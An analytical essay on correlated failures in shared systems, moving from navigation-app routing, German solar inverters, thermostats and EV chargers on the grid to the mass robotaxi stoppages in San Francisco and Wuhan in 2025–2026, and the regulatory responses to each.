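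A small average gain doesn't settle whether drivers have consented, though. People use a navigation app because they expect it to serve them, and they can't object to a detour they don't know about. Google already labels fuel-efficient routes in Maps, so it could also explain that it sometimes spreads traffic and let users turn this off. The practical argument for secrecy is that drivers who knew would refuse the slower route and undo the benefit, but fewer than 2% of trips are affected, so the scheme could still work if many drivers refused. If most did refuse, that would be a reason to doubt that they had agreed in the first place.

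Another way to get drivers to agree is to pay them. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes offering individual drivers rewards for taking other routes, which reduced congestion by up to 11% in numerical experiments. UC ITS's *Spatio-temporal Road Charge* instead proposes a charge that varies with place and time. Either method lets drivers in a hurry keep the fast route, though a charge is hardest on people with little money.

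### What a city can tell an app

Residents and local governments have tried to keep navigation apps from sending traffic down their streets. Bliss describes homeowners who reported false crashes, carried phones around to mislead the app (as a Berlin artist did with a handcart) or put up their own detour signs. Los Angeles tried to persuade the app companies to stop routing traffic through certain neighbourhoods. Leonia, New Jersey, began fining non-residents who drove through. Residents have good reason to complain about a street full of commuters, but a public street belongs to people from outside the neighbourhood too. If a well-organised area gets the apps to stop sending drivers through it, the traffic may move to an area with less influence.

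Cities have the most power over the road itself. They can ban a turn or make a street one-way, and the apps then have to reflect the new rule. Google's *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably* announces plans to cover more than 1,000 European low-emission and low-traffic zones in Maps. But apps can be slow to update. Fremont put up a new sign and reported it through a data exchange with Waze, which quickly stopped sending drivers there. Google Maps took more than three months, according to KALW (2017), even though Google owned Waze.

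A turn ban also applies to residents, who may want to keep using the street. A California bill of February 2026 would have avoided this problem by letting local authorities forbid navigation apps from sending drivers along designated "slow streets", according to LegiList's *AB 2015* (2026), while leaving the streets open to anyone who chose them without an app. The argument for such a power is that voters can replace a local government that manages their streets badly, but have no say over an app's algorithm.

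Legislators dropped that power in April. The law the governor approved in September requires only a pilot study of the apps' effects, with policy recommendations by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 2015* (2026). The California Senate Republican Caucus' *DOUBLE BAD BILL ALERT* still warned that the study would lay the foundation for banning alternative routes. One argument for leaving the apps alone is that navigation systems save Americans an estimated 175 million hours of travel a year, according to a London School of Economics report cited in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2015* (2026).

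Bayen, who later collaborated on Google's experiment, has argued that the law should require apps to cooperate with traffic agencies. This seems a better starting point than giving every suburb a veto. An agency responsible for the whole region has to consider both the streets that receive diverted cars and the streets that lose them. It could also set priorities that a company measuring speed and fuel might miss, such as keeping traffic away from schools at certain hours.

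### When a fleet operator picks the route

Cornacchia and colleagues think navigation services can't achieve a system optimum, because they can't make drivers comply or predict whether they will. A robotaxi operator doesn't have this problem with its own cars. It also benefits from spreading them out, because they delay one another.

Suppose one company runs 2,000 of the 4,000 cars in the earlier example, where the first road takes 40 minutes and the second takes T/100. The independent drivers all choose the second road. If the company sends its cars there too, every trip takes 40 minutes. Its best plan is to send 1,000 cars to each road. The second road then takes 30 minutes, the fleet averages 35, and the average for all traffic falls from 40 to 32.5. The independent drivers gain most, while half of the company's passengers still travel for 40 minutes.

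Those passengers have even less say than someone using a navigation app, who can leave the recommended route. The company becomes responsible for treating them fairly relative to one another. It could share out the slower trips or charge less for them, but it could also sell the faster route to whoever pays more.

A fleet can also repeat one poor choice many times. Up to 50 Waymo cars a day, sometimes one every five minutes, drove into a dead end in San Francisco, turned round and left, according to VTM's *Přijedou, otočí se a odjedou*. At the time, the cars had staff behind the wheel, who could tell residents only that the cars seemed to be programmed that way.

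On the other hand, a regulator knows whom to instruct when one company runs a fleet. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents that included three of them driving into a construction zone. The company suspended freeway rides in California and other states the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). An authority could not redirect a navigation app's users as easily, because each of them can ignore the app's directions. But banning a fleet from freeways also moves its longer trips to city streets, so the regulator shares responsibility for the traffic there.

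## Household devices that act in step on the power grid

Household devices on the power grid can act in step without exchanging messages, much as drivers who follow the same forecast can crowd onto one road. A home solar system in Hamburg and another in Munich never communicate, but both feed the same grid, and if they follow the same rule, they will switch off at the same moment.

A grid stores almost no energy beyond the rotation of the heavy generators in its power stations, so the stations have to produce as much power as customers use from one second to the next. When customers use more than the stations produce, the generators slow down, and when there is a surplus they speed up. Grid frequency measures how fast they turn. In Europe it should be 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current a second. A higher frequency means too much power and a lower one too little, and any device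 on the grid can measure the frequency itself.

Automatic controls respond when the frequency deviates by only 0.01 Hz, according to *Systemstabilität im Umbruch*. If it falls to 49.0 Hz, operators start cutting off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Döring, Beier and colleagues modelled how fast the frequency can fall in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (2018), a study for the German economics ministry. With their settings, a sudden loss of 1% of supply starts the frequency falling by 0.05 Hz a second. On a grid carrying 300 gigawatts (GW), that is a loss of 3 GW, the most the European grid's reserve can cover. A loss of 9 GW would start the frequency falling three times as fast, and without any response it would drop from 50.2 to 49.0 Hz in eight seconds.

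### The 50.2 Hz problem

In 2005 and 2006, new German rules required generators on the low-voltage network, which serves homes and small businesses, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This makes sense for a single rooftop solar system, because the frequency is high when there is too much power, and switching off removes a little of it. Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys points out that solar power was also negligible at the time. By mid-2012, Germany had about 31 GW of solar power, roughly 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

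The inverter, which converts a solar panel's direct current into alternating current, measures the frequency and applies the rule. Hundreds of thousands of inverters now had the same threshold. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the economics ministry (BMWi), reports that about 9 GW could have switched off at once in sunny weather. If a surplus of 2 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, losing 9 GW would have turned it into a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve. Döring put the worst case in 2012 at about 14 GW.

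The frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006. Both events happened at night, so no solar power was lost.

The switch-off would be a common-mode failure that follows directly from the rule in each inverter. The next stage would be emergent, because the falling frequency would cause other generators to disconnect. According to BMWi, wind farms, biomass plants and small hydroelectric stations with a total capacity of 27 GW were set to disconnect at 49.5 Hz.

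Döring and colleagues simulated such a chain for a hypothetical day with strong sun and low demand, using the generators across Europe that still had risky settings. When a cable exporting 2 GW failed, the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz and nearly 6 GW of generation switched off. The frequency then fell below 49.8 Hz, which disconnected more generators. Twelve seconds after the cable failed, the frequency dropped past 49.5 Hz, and the total generation lost grew to almost 17 GW. At that point, only cutting off districts could have kept the grid running.

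They also tried the same cable failure in every hour of 2015, using that year's actual weather and demand. The frequency passed 50.2 Hz in nearly 400 of those hours, but all of them were at night, when demand is low and solar panels produce nothing. At most 650 megawatts (MW) switched off, which the grid could handle. The dangerous combination was therefore possible but unlikely, at least with that year's demand.

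### Refitting the inverters

A German ordinance of July 2012, the *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes*, required local network operators to change the settings of existing solar systems. On the low-voltage network, it covered only systems of more than 10 kilowatts, so most family homes were exempt.

Where an inverter allowed it, the electrician set it to reduce output gradually as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz. In Döring and colleagues' model, a system gives up 40% of its output for each further hertz, or 4% at 50.3 Hz. Inverters that supported only a fixed switch-off point received one of 16 values between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, and the ordinance required the capacity in each control area to be spread evenly across these values. With 9 GW spread over 16 values, about 560 MW disconnects at each, well within the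 reserve. These inverters also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to stop them from switching on and off repeatedly. An inverter could stay as it was if even changing its switch-off point would have required replacing it.

The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, the German forum that writes technical rules for power networks, put the number of systems to refit at about 315,000 and the cost at 65 to 175 million euros. The count was too low, and the cost estimate probably was too. Solar Industry's *Utilities Tackle Smart Inverter Deployment* gives roughly 440,000 systems and cost estimates from 100 million to more than 300 million euros. Döring and colleagues say the programme covered about 500,000 systems, including larger ones at higher voltages.

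Most of the cost came from site visits, because an electrician had to go to each system even though changing the setting was usually a small software job. By autumn 2013 network operators had refitted 14,330 systems for about 12.7 million euros, according to the grid operators' page *System Stability Regulation*. That is nearly 890 euros per system, though these early systems were large, with 13 or 14 inverters each. About half the work was done by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The ordinance's final deadline was the end of that year, but the refit was still far from complete at the end of 2015 and was finished by the end of 2018.

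A similar problem was much easier to fix in Hawaii. Solar Industry reports that the manufacturer Enphase reprogrammed 800,000 small inverters there over the internet in one day so that they would stay connected during grid disturbances. The inverters controlled 140 MW, about half the solar capacity on the island of Oahu.

Germany's refit could not fully protect the country, because the whole continental grid shares one frequency. By 2018 only Germany and Italy had carried out refit programmes. Döring and colleagues found that a sudden loss of 3 GW of generation would have pushed the frequency below 49.0 Hz in about 340 hours of the year, mostly in the daytime at weekends and on holidays. Refitting another 3 GW of generators, all outside Germany, in addition to the programmes already under way would have prevented this in every hour they simulated.

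BSW-Solar (2025), the German solar industry's association, rejects claims that solar systems would still switch off en masse above 50.2 Hz. The association has an obvious interest, but the 2018 study also described the remaining risk at high frequency as small, and low frequency as a much greater concern.

### Thermostats that start at six

Devices can also act together because they follow similar schedules. Many smart thermostats let a house cool overnight and warm it again before people get up. If hundreds of homes have theirs set for 6 a.m., electricity demand peaks at 6:05, according to GPS Daily's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids*. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, 2022), which used data donated by Ecobee thermostat owners, found that these schedules increased peak demand by nearly 50%.

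Normally, heaters in different houses cycle on and off at different times, which keeps their combined demand fairly even. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 4 kW heat pump that runs half the time on a cold morning. Together the pumps use about 2 MW. If they all start at 6 a.m. in cold houses, they use 4 MW until the houses warm up. In a New York winter, 6 a.m. is about an hour before daylight, so solar panels aren't generating and fossil-fuel power stations have to supply the extra power.

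About 40% of American households had a smart thermostat by 2022, according to Rives (2022). Most owners keep the factory schedule, and many don't know how to program the device, according to Slashdot's summary of the findings. A manufacturer that picks 6 a.m. as a convenient default therefore sets the heating time for many homes. Owners save only 5 to 8% of their energy, although the thermostats could save 25 to 30%.

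The morning peak is mainly a future problem because most of these homes still burn fuel for heat. Zhang told Utility Dive that heat pumps were still relatively rare, but that the peak would become a problem as heating switched to electricity.

### Random delays for car chargers

Car chargers could produce a sharper peak, since they reach full power almost immediately and drivers have a good reason to start them at the same time, such as midnight if electricity gets cheaper then. A rule against charging at busy times can have the same effect. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new chargers in Great Britain to avoid, by default, the weekday peak hours of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. This moves demand out of the early evening, but it could also cause many cars to start charging at exactly 10 p.m.

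The regulations deal with this by making each charger wait for a random time, which by default is up to 600 seconds and is chosen to the nearest second. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be adjusted remotely.

If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each start at once, they add 700 MW of demand, about the output of a large power station. If each starts at a random time within a ten-minute period, they add about 70 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to increase their output. With so many chargers, random starts are spread very evenly. An average of 10,000 start in each of the ten minutes, and the actual number is usually within about 1% of that. Spreading the starts over half an hour lowers the increase to about 23 MW a minute.

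The average driver loses five minutes of charging, or a little over half a kilowatt-hour, and only if the car has to leave before it is full. The method needs no messages and no list of who goes when, so it works even if the internet connection fails. The German refit did need a list, which gave network operators the right setting for each type of inverter.

A random delay makes demand rise more slowly but doesn't reduce it. After ten minutes the cars draw the full 700 MW, and a street cable that can't carry every car at once will still be overloaded. To prevent that, somebody has to coordinate the charging so that it is spread across the night.

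Companies can already pause or slow some chargers when the grid is short of power. According to myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained*, chargers providing this service are exempt from the ten-minute delay. The exemption is reasonable because a charger that waits ten minutes is of little use in an emergency. But it removes the automatic protection against chargers all starting at once, so the company has to stagger them when it switches them back on.

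### Batteries that act together on purpose

A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries, that a company controls together to do the work of a power station. In the largest test so far in California, home batteries across the state began feeding the grid at exactly 7 p.m. on 29 July 2025 and continued for two hours. They supplied an average of 539 MW according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test*, or 535 MW according to *Power to the People* by PG&E, one of the utilities involved. Roughly 100,000 batteries took part, so each supplied a little over 5 kW on average.

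The British delay is meant to prevent thousands of devices from changing their output at the same second. In the California test, this was useful because the grid operator knew about it in advance. According to pv magazine's *100,000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (2025), the companies that controlled the batteries had arranged the test with the operator, the state energy commission and the three main utilities.

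The batteries held a steady output and covered about 1.9% of the evening peak in demand left after solar and wind. Brattle, the consultancy that analysed the test, thought such events should help convince grid operators that they can plan around these batteries. One scheduled evening is fairly weak evidence that they can, since operators also need to know how many batteries will respond at short notice, or on the third hot evening in a row. But virtual power plants are getting more regular use. SEIA (2025), the American solar industry's association, says that the company Sunrun supplied more than 340 MW from several states and Puerto Rico on the evening of 24 June 2025.

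Smaller places are trying virtual power plants too. In the US Virgin Islands' first test, hundreds of batteries produced 1 MW, according to the Virgin Islands Energy Office's *Powerwalls Become a Power Plant*. The office hopes to use the batteries to avoid cutting off customers when the islands run short of power. In California, the electricity supplier MCE plans to expand a virtual power plant from the city of Richmond to its whole service area, according to *The Richmond Advanced Energy Community Project* (Schorske, Sentieri and Brennan, 2025).

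### Hijacked appliances

Security researchers have long warned that an attacker who took over enough heaters, chargers or batteries could disturb a grid by switching them all at once, without breaking into a power station or control room. The 50.2 Hz problem shows that the danger is real, since the grid responds the same way whether a common setting or an intruder causes the switch-off. An intruder could also choose the worst moment, so the low odds of an accidental coincidence are less reassuring.

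Remote control lets a company correct a bad setting quickly, but anyone who gained the same access could do harm just as quickly. Enphase corrected one remotely in a day, while Germany, without remote control, needed years of site visits. The British regulations set security requirements for chargers, including rules on passwords and software. A sensible further protection would be to make some limits, such as a minimum random delay, impossible to remove by remote command.

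### Who sets the rule and who can override it

German law on the safety of energy equipment sets only the aim and leaves the technical details to VDE FNN, the private body behind the 2011 study. Anyone who follows VDE FNN's rules is presumed to have met the legal standard, which reduces their risk of liability, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). An installer who set an inverter to switch off at 50.2 Hz in 2008 was therefore doing the job properly. The mistake was in the common rule, which nobody had revised in time for the growth of solar power.

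Owners had little say in the refit either. Only qualified installers and inverter makers could carry it out, and an owner who refused to cooperate could lose the guaranteed payment for solar power. Electricity customers as a whole, rather than the individual owners, paid for the work through network charges and a levy. This seems fair, since the owners had followed the rules and everyone benefited from a stable grid.

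German transmission operators can order local networks to cut generation in an emergency. *Stromspitzen und die Auswirkungen auf die Systemstabilität* (2024), a presentation on solar peaks, warns that they may have to do so if Germany keeps adding solar systems that nobody can control remotely. These systems keep feeding the grid even when surplus power has pushed the price below zero. Total solar capacity passed 100 GW in 2024, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025). That is more than three times the capacity when the refit began.

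According to Bird & Bird's *United Kingdom*, British drivers can change or remove the off-peak setting after first using the charger, but the regulations bar them from overriding some default functions where that could be unsafe. Thermostat owners can change any setting but mostly keep the defaults. Adding a random delay of a few minutes to the factory schedule would help keep thermostats from all switching at once. It would barely affect comfort, and owners wouldn't have to change any settings themselves.

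Householders are most likely to know about the arrangement when someone pays them to join. The Virgin Islands scheme offers $1,000 per battery, up to $4,000, for the use of part of the battery's capacity. Myenergi instead tells customers that their chargers will be enrolled in a service run by its partner Axle Energy, though it admits that the industry has much to explain before drivers are happy to hand over some control.

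## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

One company's robotaxis have even more in common than solar inverters with the same setting. They run the same software, use the same mobile networks and rely on the same staff for help. On three evenings between December 2025 and July 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic, twice in San Francisco and once in Wuhan, China.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

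On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. But a car may first request confirmation from remote assistance staff, who answer its questions without driving it. It then waits at the intersection until someone replies, which normally happens quickly.

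Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. The timeline below combines both accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are already out, but Waymo sees no notable problems |
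| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo car that is blocking a fire crew |
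| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. Companies have to report every stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help, and Waymo logged 1,593 of them. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

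Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Only 829 cars were in the area, but Local News Matters wrote that the blackout made over 1,500 of the vehicles inoperable, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. The cars averaged 1.9 stops each, and a car that waited at three dark intersections in a row would count as three stops.

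The city's evidence shows that some of the stops did harm. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city was receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

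The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand.

Waymo replied that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, so the total doesn't measure the company's effect on traffic. Some cars stopped because of erratic drivers, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. The retrievals also included cars parked out of the way. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of these, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

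These objections to the total are fair, but they don't account for the ambulance or the calls on hold. If a car stopped because of a stationary vehicle ahead, that vehicle may have been another Waymo. The location and length of each stop would show how much traffic the cars held up. Waymo reports detailed data on stops to the commission but claims it is confidential, so the city can't use it to check the effect on traffic.

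### How the requests piled up

A service that normally answers within moments can fall far behind when requests arrive faster than its agents can clear them. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't come from Waymo, that 70 agents are on duty and each clears one request a minute. As long as well under 70 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 90, the agents still clear only 70, and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 8.6 minutes (600/70) for an answer.

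The agents in this example work as fast as before, and every car follows its instructions. The size of the operation doesn't matter either. With 7 agents and 9 requests a minute, the wait after half an hour is also 8.6 minutes.

A backlog also lasts longer than the surge that caused it. If requests fall to 50 a minute after the first half hour, the agents need another half hour to catch up. This may help explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo suspended its service, although the cars also had to drive through dark streets to find parking or return to the depot.

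In traffic the problem gets worse because a waiting car blocks the cars behind it, and some of those then need help too. If each waiting car causes one extra request for every 50 minutes it waits, the backlog adds to its own growth. A car that requests help after half an hour then waits 11.7 minutes instead of 8.6, and one that requests help after an hour waits 33 minutes instead of 17.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the company's software and remote assistance treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. If five robotaxis are stopped in one lane, for instance, none can move until an agent answers the first car's request, but agents who take requests in order of arrival may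 answer the other four first. The early reservation system for intersections had a similar fault, because it let cars at the back of a lane book space that the car at the front needed.

Smith wrote before Waymo had fully explained what happened. He considered whether the blackout had cut the cars' wireless connection, whether the cars had rejected the advice they received, and whether more requests had arrived than the staff could handle. Waymo's later account supports the last explanation.

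### One cause, many cars

The surge in requests was a common-mode failure because Waymo had given every car the same rule about when to ask for help, and the blackout gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once. The jams that followed were emergent, since Waymo had not programmed its robotaxis to hold each other up.

An earlier and much less serious example came in 2024, when Waymo cars honked at one another in a San Francisco car park. The Drive called it a "4 am honking spree" that kept waking the neighbours. Honking at a vehicle that comes too close is sensible on a street, but in a car park full of robotaxis, that vehicle is usually another robotaxi, which honks too.

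A shared fault can stop many cars at once without changing the average number stuck. If each of 100 cars is stuck 1% of the time, one is stuck on average. If they get stuck independently, ten or more will be stuck at the same moment in only about one in 13 million checks. If a shared cause stops all 100 together 1% of the time, the average is still one, but at any moment either none or all of them are stuck. The Next Web (2026) makes the same point by noting that a human driver who falls ill at the wheel creates one hazard, while a fault across a fleet creates dozens or hundreds.

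The rule about asking for confirmation has a history much like that of the German solar inverters. Waymo introduced the rule as a precaution when it had few cars, and it worked well in smaller power cuts. The company admits that it had to adapt the rule to the present size of its fleet.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says that it has made several changes since the blackout:

- An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner.
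- Staff can mark a whole region as being without power. Cars there then have the information they need to cross dark intersections with fewer requests.
- The company has given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.
- It keeps a line open to the city during large events.

Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's product director as saying that cars in a regional blackout "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If this is true, it is the most important change. In the illustrative queue, cutting requests by 22%, from 90 a minute to 70, would stop the backlog from growing. Doing the same by hiring would take 20 more agents, who would have little to do on most days.

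The change removes only one cause of a surge, however. It also relies on the cars judging dark intersections well enough without confirmation. Waymo said in its filing that they recognised dark lights in the vast majority of cases that day, but a car that wrongly drives on is more dangerous than one that waits.

At the March hearing, a Waymo manager accepted that the company had not communicated well with emergency services, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how large a surge the company could now handle.

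### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Four weeks after the hearing, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads across Wuhan, although there had been no blackout. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They said more than 100 cars were affected and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

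Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but many passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that usually takes 20 minutes, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Zhen Wang, 2026). He couldn't reach customer service, and after about half an hour an automated message cited a "network issue". Other drivers rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries.

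The official finding is still missing. Two explanations have circulated, and neither has been confirmed.

One possible explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers and were programmed to stop when that happened. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the event, presents this as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software. This explanation fits the message that Lu heard, although companies blame "the network" for many different problems.

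The other explanation is that Baidu's own engineers stopped the cars. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report based on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary investigation reached this conclusion. The engineers supposedly wanted to collect data and, without permission, ordered moving cars to stop where they were. Carscoops attributes the claim to an unnamed source. Investigators expected to finish their report by the end of May, but by late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. In September Baidu had still not explained it, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

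Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the cars lost their connection, Wuhan was another common-mode failure, in which every car applied the same rule to the same fault, and the company needs a better rule. If engineers gave the order, the cars were carrying out a central plan, and the company needs stricter control over who may send commands to the whole fleet. Waymo needs the same control over its new ability to instruct all its cars during a blackout.

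### The Chinese permit freeze

In April four Chinese government bodies called in eight companies that develop automated vehicles and told them to inspect their own operations. At the end of the month Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities. The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not verify the report at the time. Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running, while Baidu's cars in Wuhan stayed off the road.

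The freeze lasted about three months. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that regulators had completed an industry-wide safety review in late June and were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. By 3 August people could again hail Baidu robotaxis in three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Service resumed only on the outskirts, where traffic is simpler.

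Stopping every company from expanding because of one company's failure was reasonable if regulators didn't yet know the cause, since other fleets could have had the same weakness. But a review whose findings stay secret does little to help other cities that are about to admit the same cars. Baidu began road tests in London with Uber and Freenow in July, while its Wuhan service was still closed.

### Where a car should stop

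When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle may stop. Pulling over is usually less risky than stopping in a traffic lane, but a car that has lost its steering or sensors may have to stop at once.

Nobody has shown that the cars in Wuhan were in that position. Lu's car eventually drove itself to the roadside, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. By then he had been stuck for nearly two hours, and he still didn't dare get out. If the car could pull over then, it may have been able to do so at the start. Zhu thinks cars in this situation should move to the roadside.

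Smith has argued for four years that the definition should set a minimum standard for every stop. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. Level 3 relies on a person who can take over, and an empty robotaxi has nobody on board. The change would therefore make it hard for a company to call its cars driverless if they depend on a quick response from someone else.

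One objection to a strict minimum is that it could make a car with faulty sensors cross two lanes of fast traffic to reach a safe place. The minimum would have to depend on which of the car's systems still work. A car that has lost only its radio connection can still sense its surroundings and steer, so it should be able to leave the lane.

China finished drafting a mandatory national standard along these lines on 16 June and submitted it for approval. It would require an automated vehicle to choose a reasonable course of action with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff.

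A rule that works for one car may not be enough for a group. The first robotaxi to pull over on a narrow street takes the space that the second one needs, and a hundred cars pulling over at once can block bus stops and fire hydrants. An operator can reduce this problem by assigning its cars different places to stop, if it can still communicate with them. After suspending its service in December, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

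### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

On Independence Day more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. When they left, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow truck.

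This time the roads were full, the bridge was closed, and many people in the crowd lost mobile phone service. The new procedure for blackouts could not help because traffic lights were not the problem. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help. He added that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

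SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis waiting behind a disabled Waymo at an intersection. Human drivers further back slowly realised that the cars weren't moving and overtook them one by one. To a single car, a stationary car ahead on a crowded street looks like part of an ordinary queue, where it is polite to wait. If the disabled car could still report its condition, Waymo had the information it needed to send the others around it. Here too, treating each car separately seems to have made matters worse.

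Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion and said its roadside team had worked quickly with the authorities to clear the cars. The congestion was real, and most of it would have occurred without robotaxis. Uber wrote to the city blaming Waymo for many of the obstructions, but its letter is weak evidence because the two companies compete for passengers.

Two weeks later, on 18 July, another power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo paused part of its service there on its own initiative, according to 世界新聞網's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論*. In December, it had suspended service almost an hour after requests surged, so it seems to have learned to act sooner. Pausing avoids a jam, but it doesn't show whether the cars could now handle dark traffic lights.

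### The crash record and the stoppages

Waymo says its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. If the figure is even roughly right, robotaxis prevent serious injuries every week, while the stoppages have mostly delayed people. Taking the cars off the road because of three evenings of stoppages would probably lead to more injuries.

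But a crash record would not include a patient whose condition worsened while an ambulance was stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. It also describes average conditions, while the stoppages happened in highly unusual ones, when the city most needed clear streets. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. Waymo's growing fleet now has nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, and a larger fleet can produce a larger surge.

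Power cuts happen too often to be called edge cases, meaning events too unusual to plan for, though the industry often uses the term for such situations. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre told Axios that "California loses power all the time" (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Fireworks on Independence Day are even easier to foresee. In July 2026 the federal road safety regulator also rejected the term for emergency scenes, in a letter to developers about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

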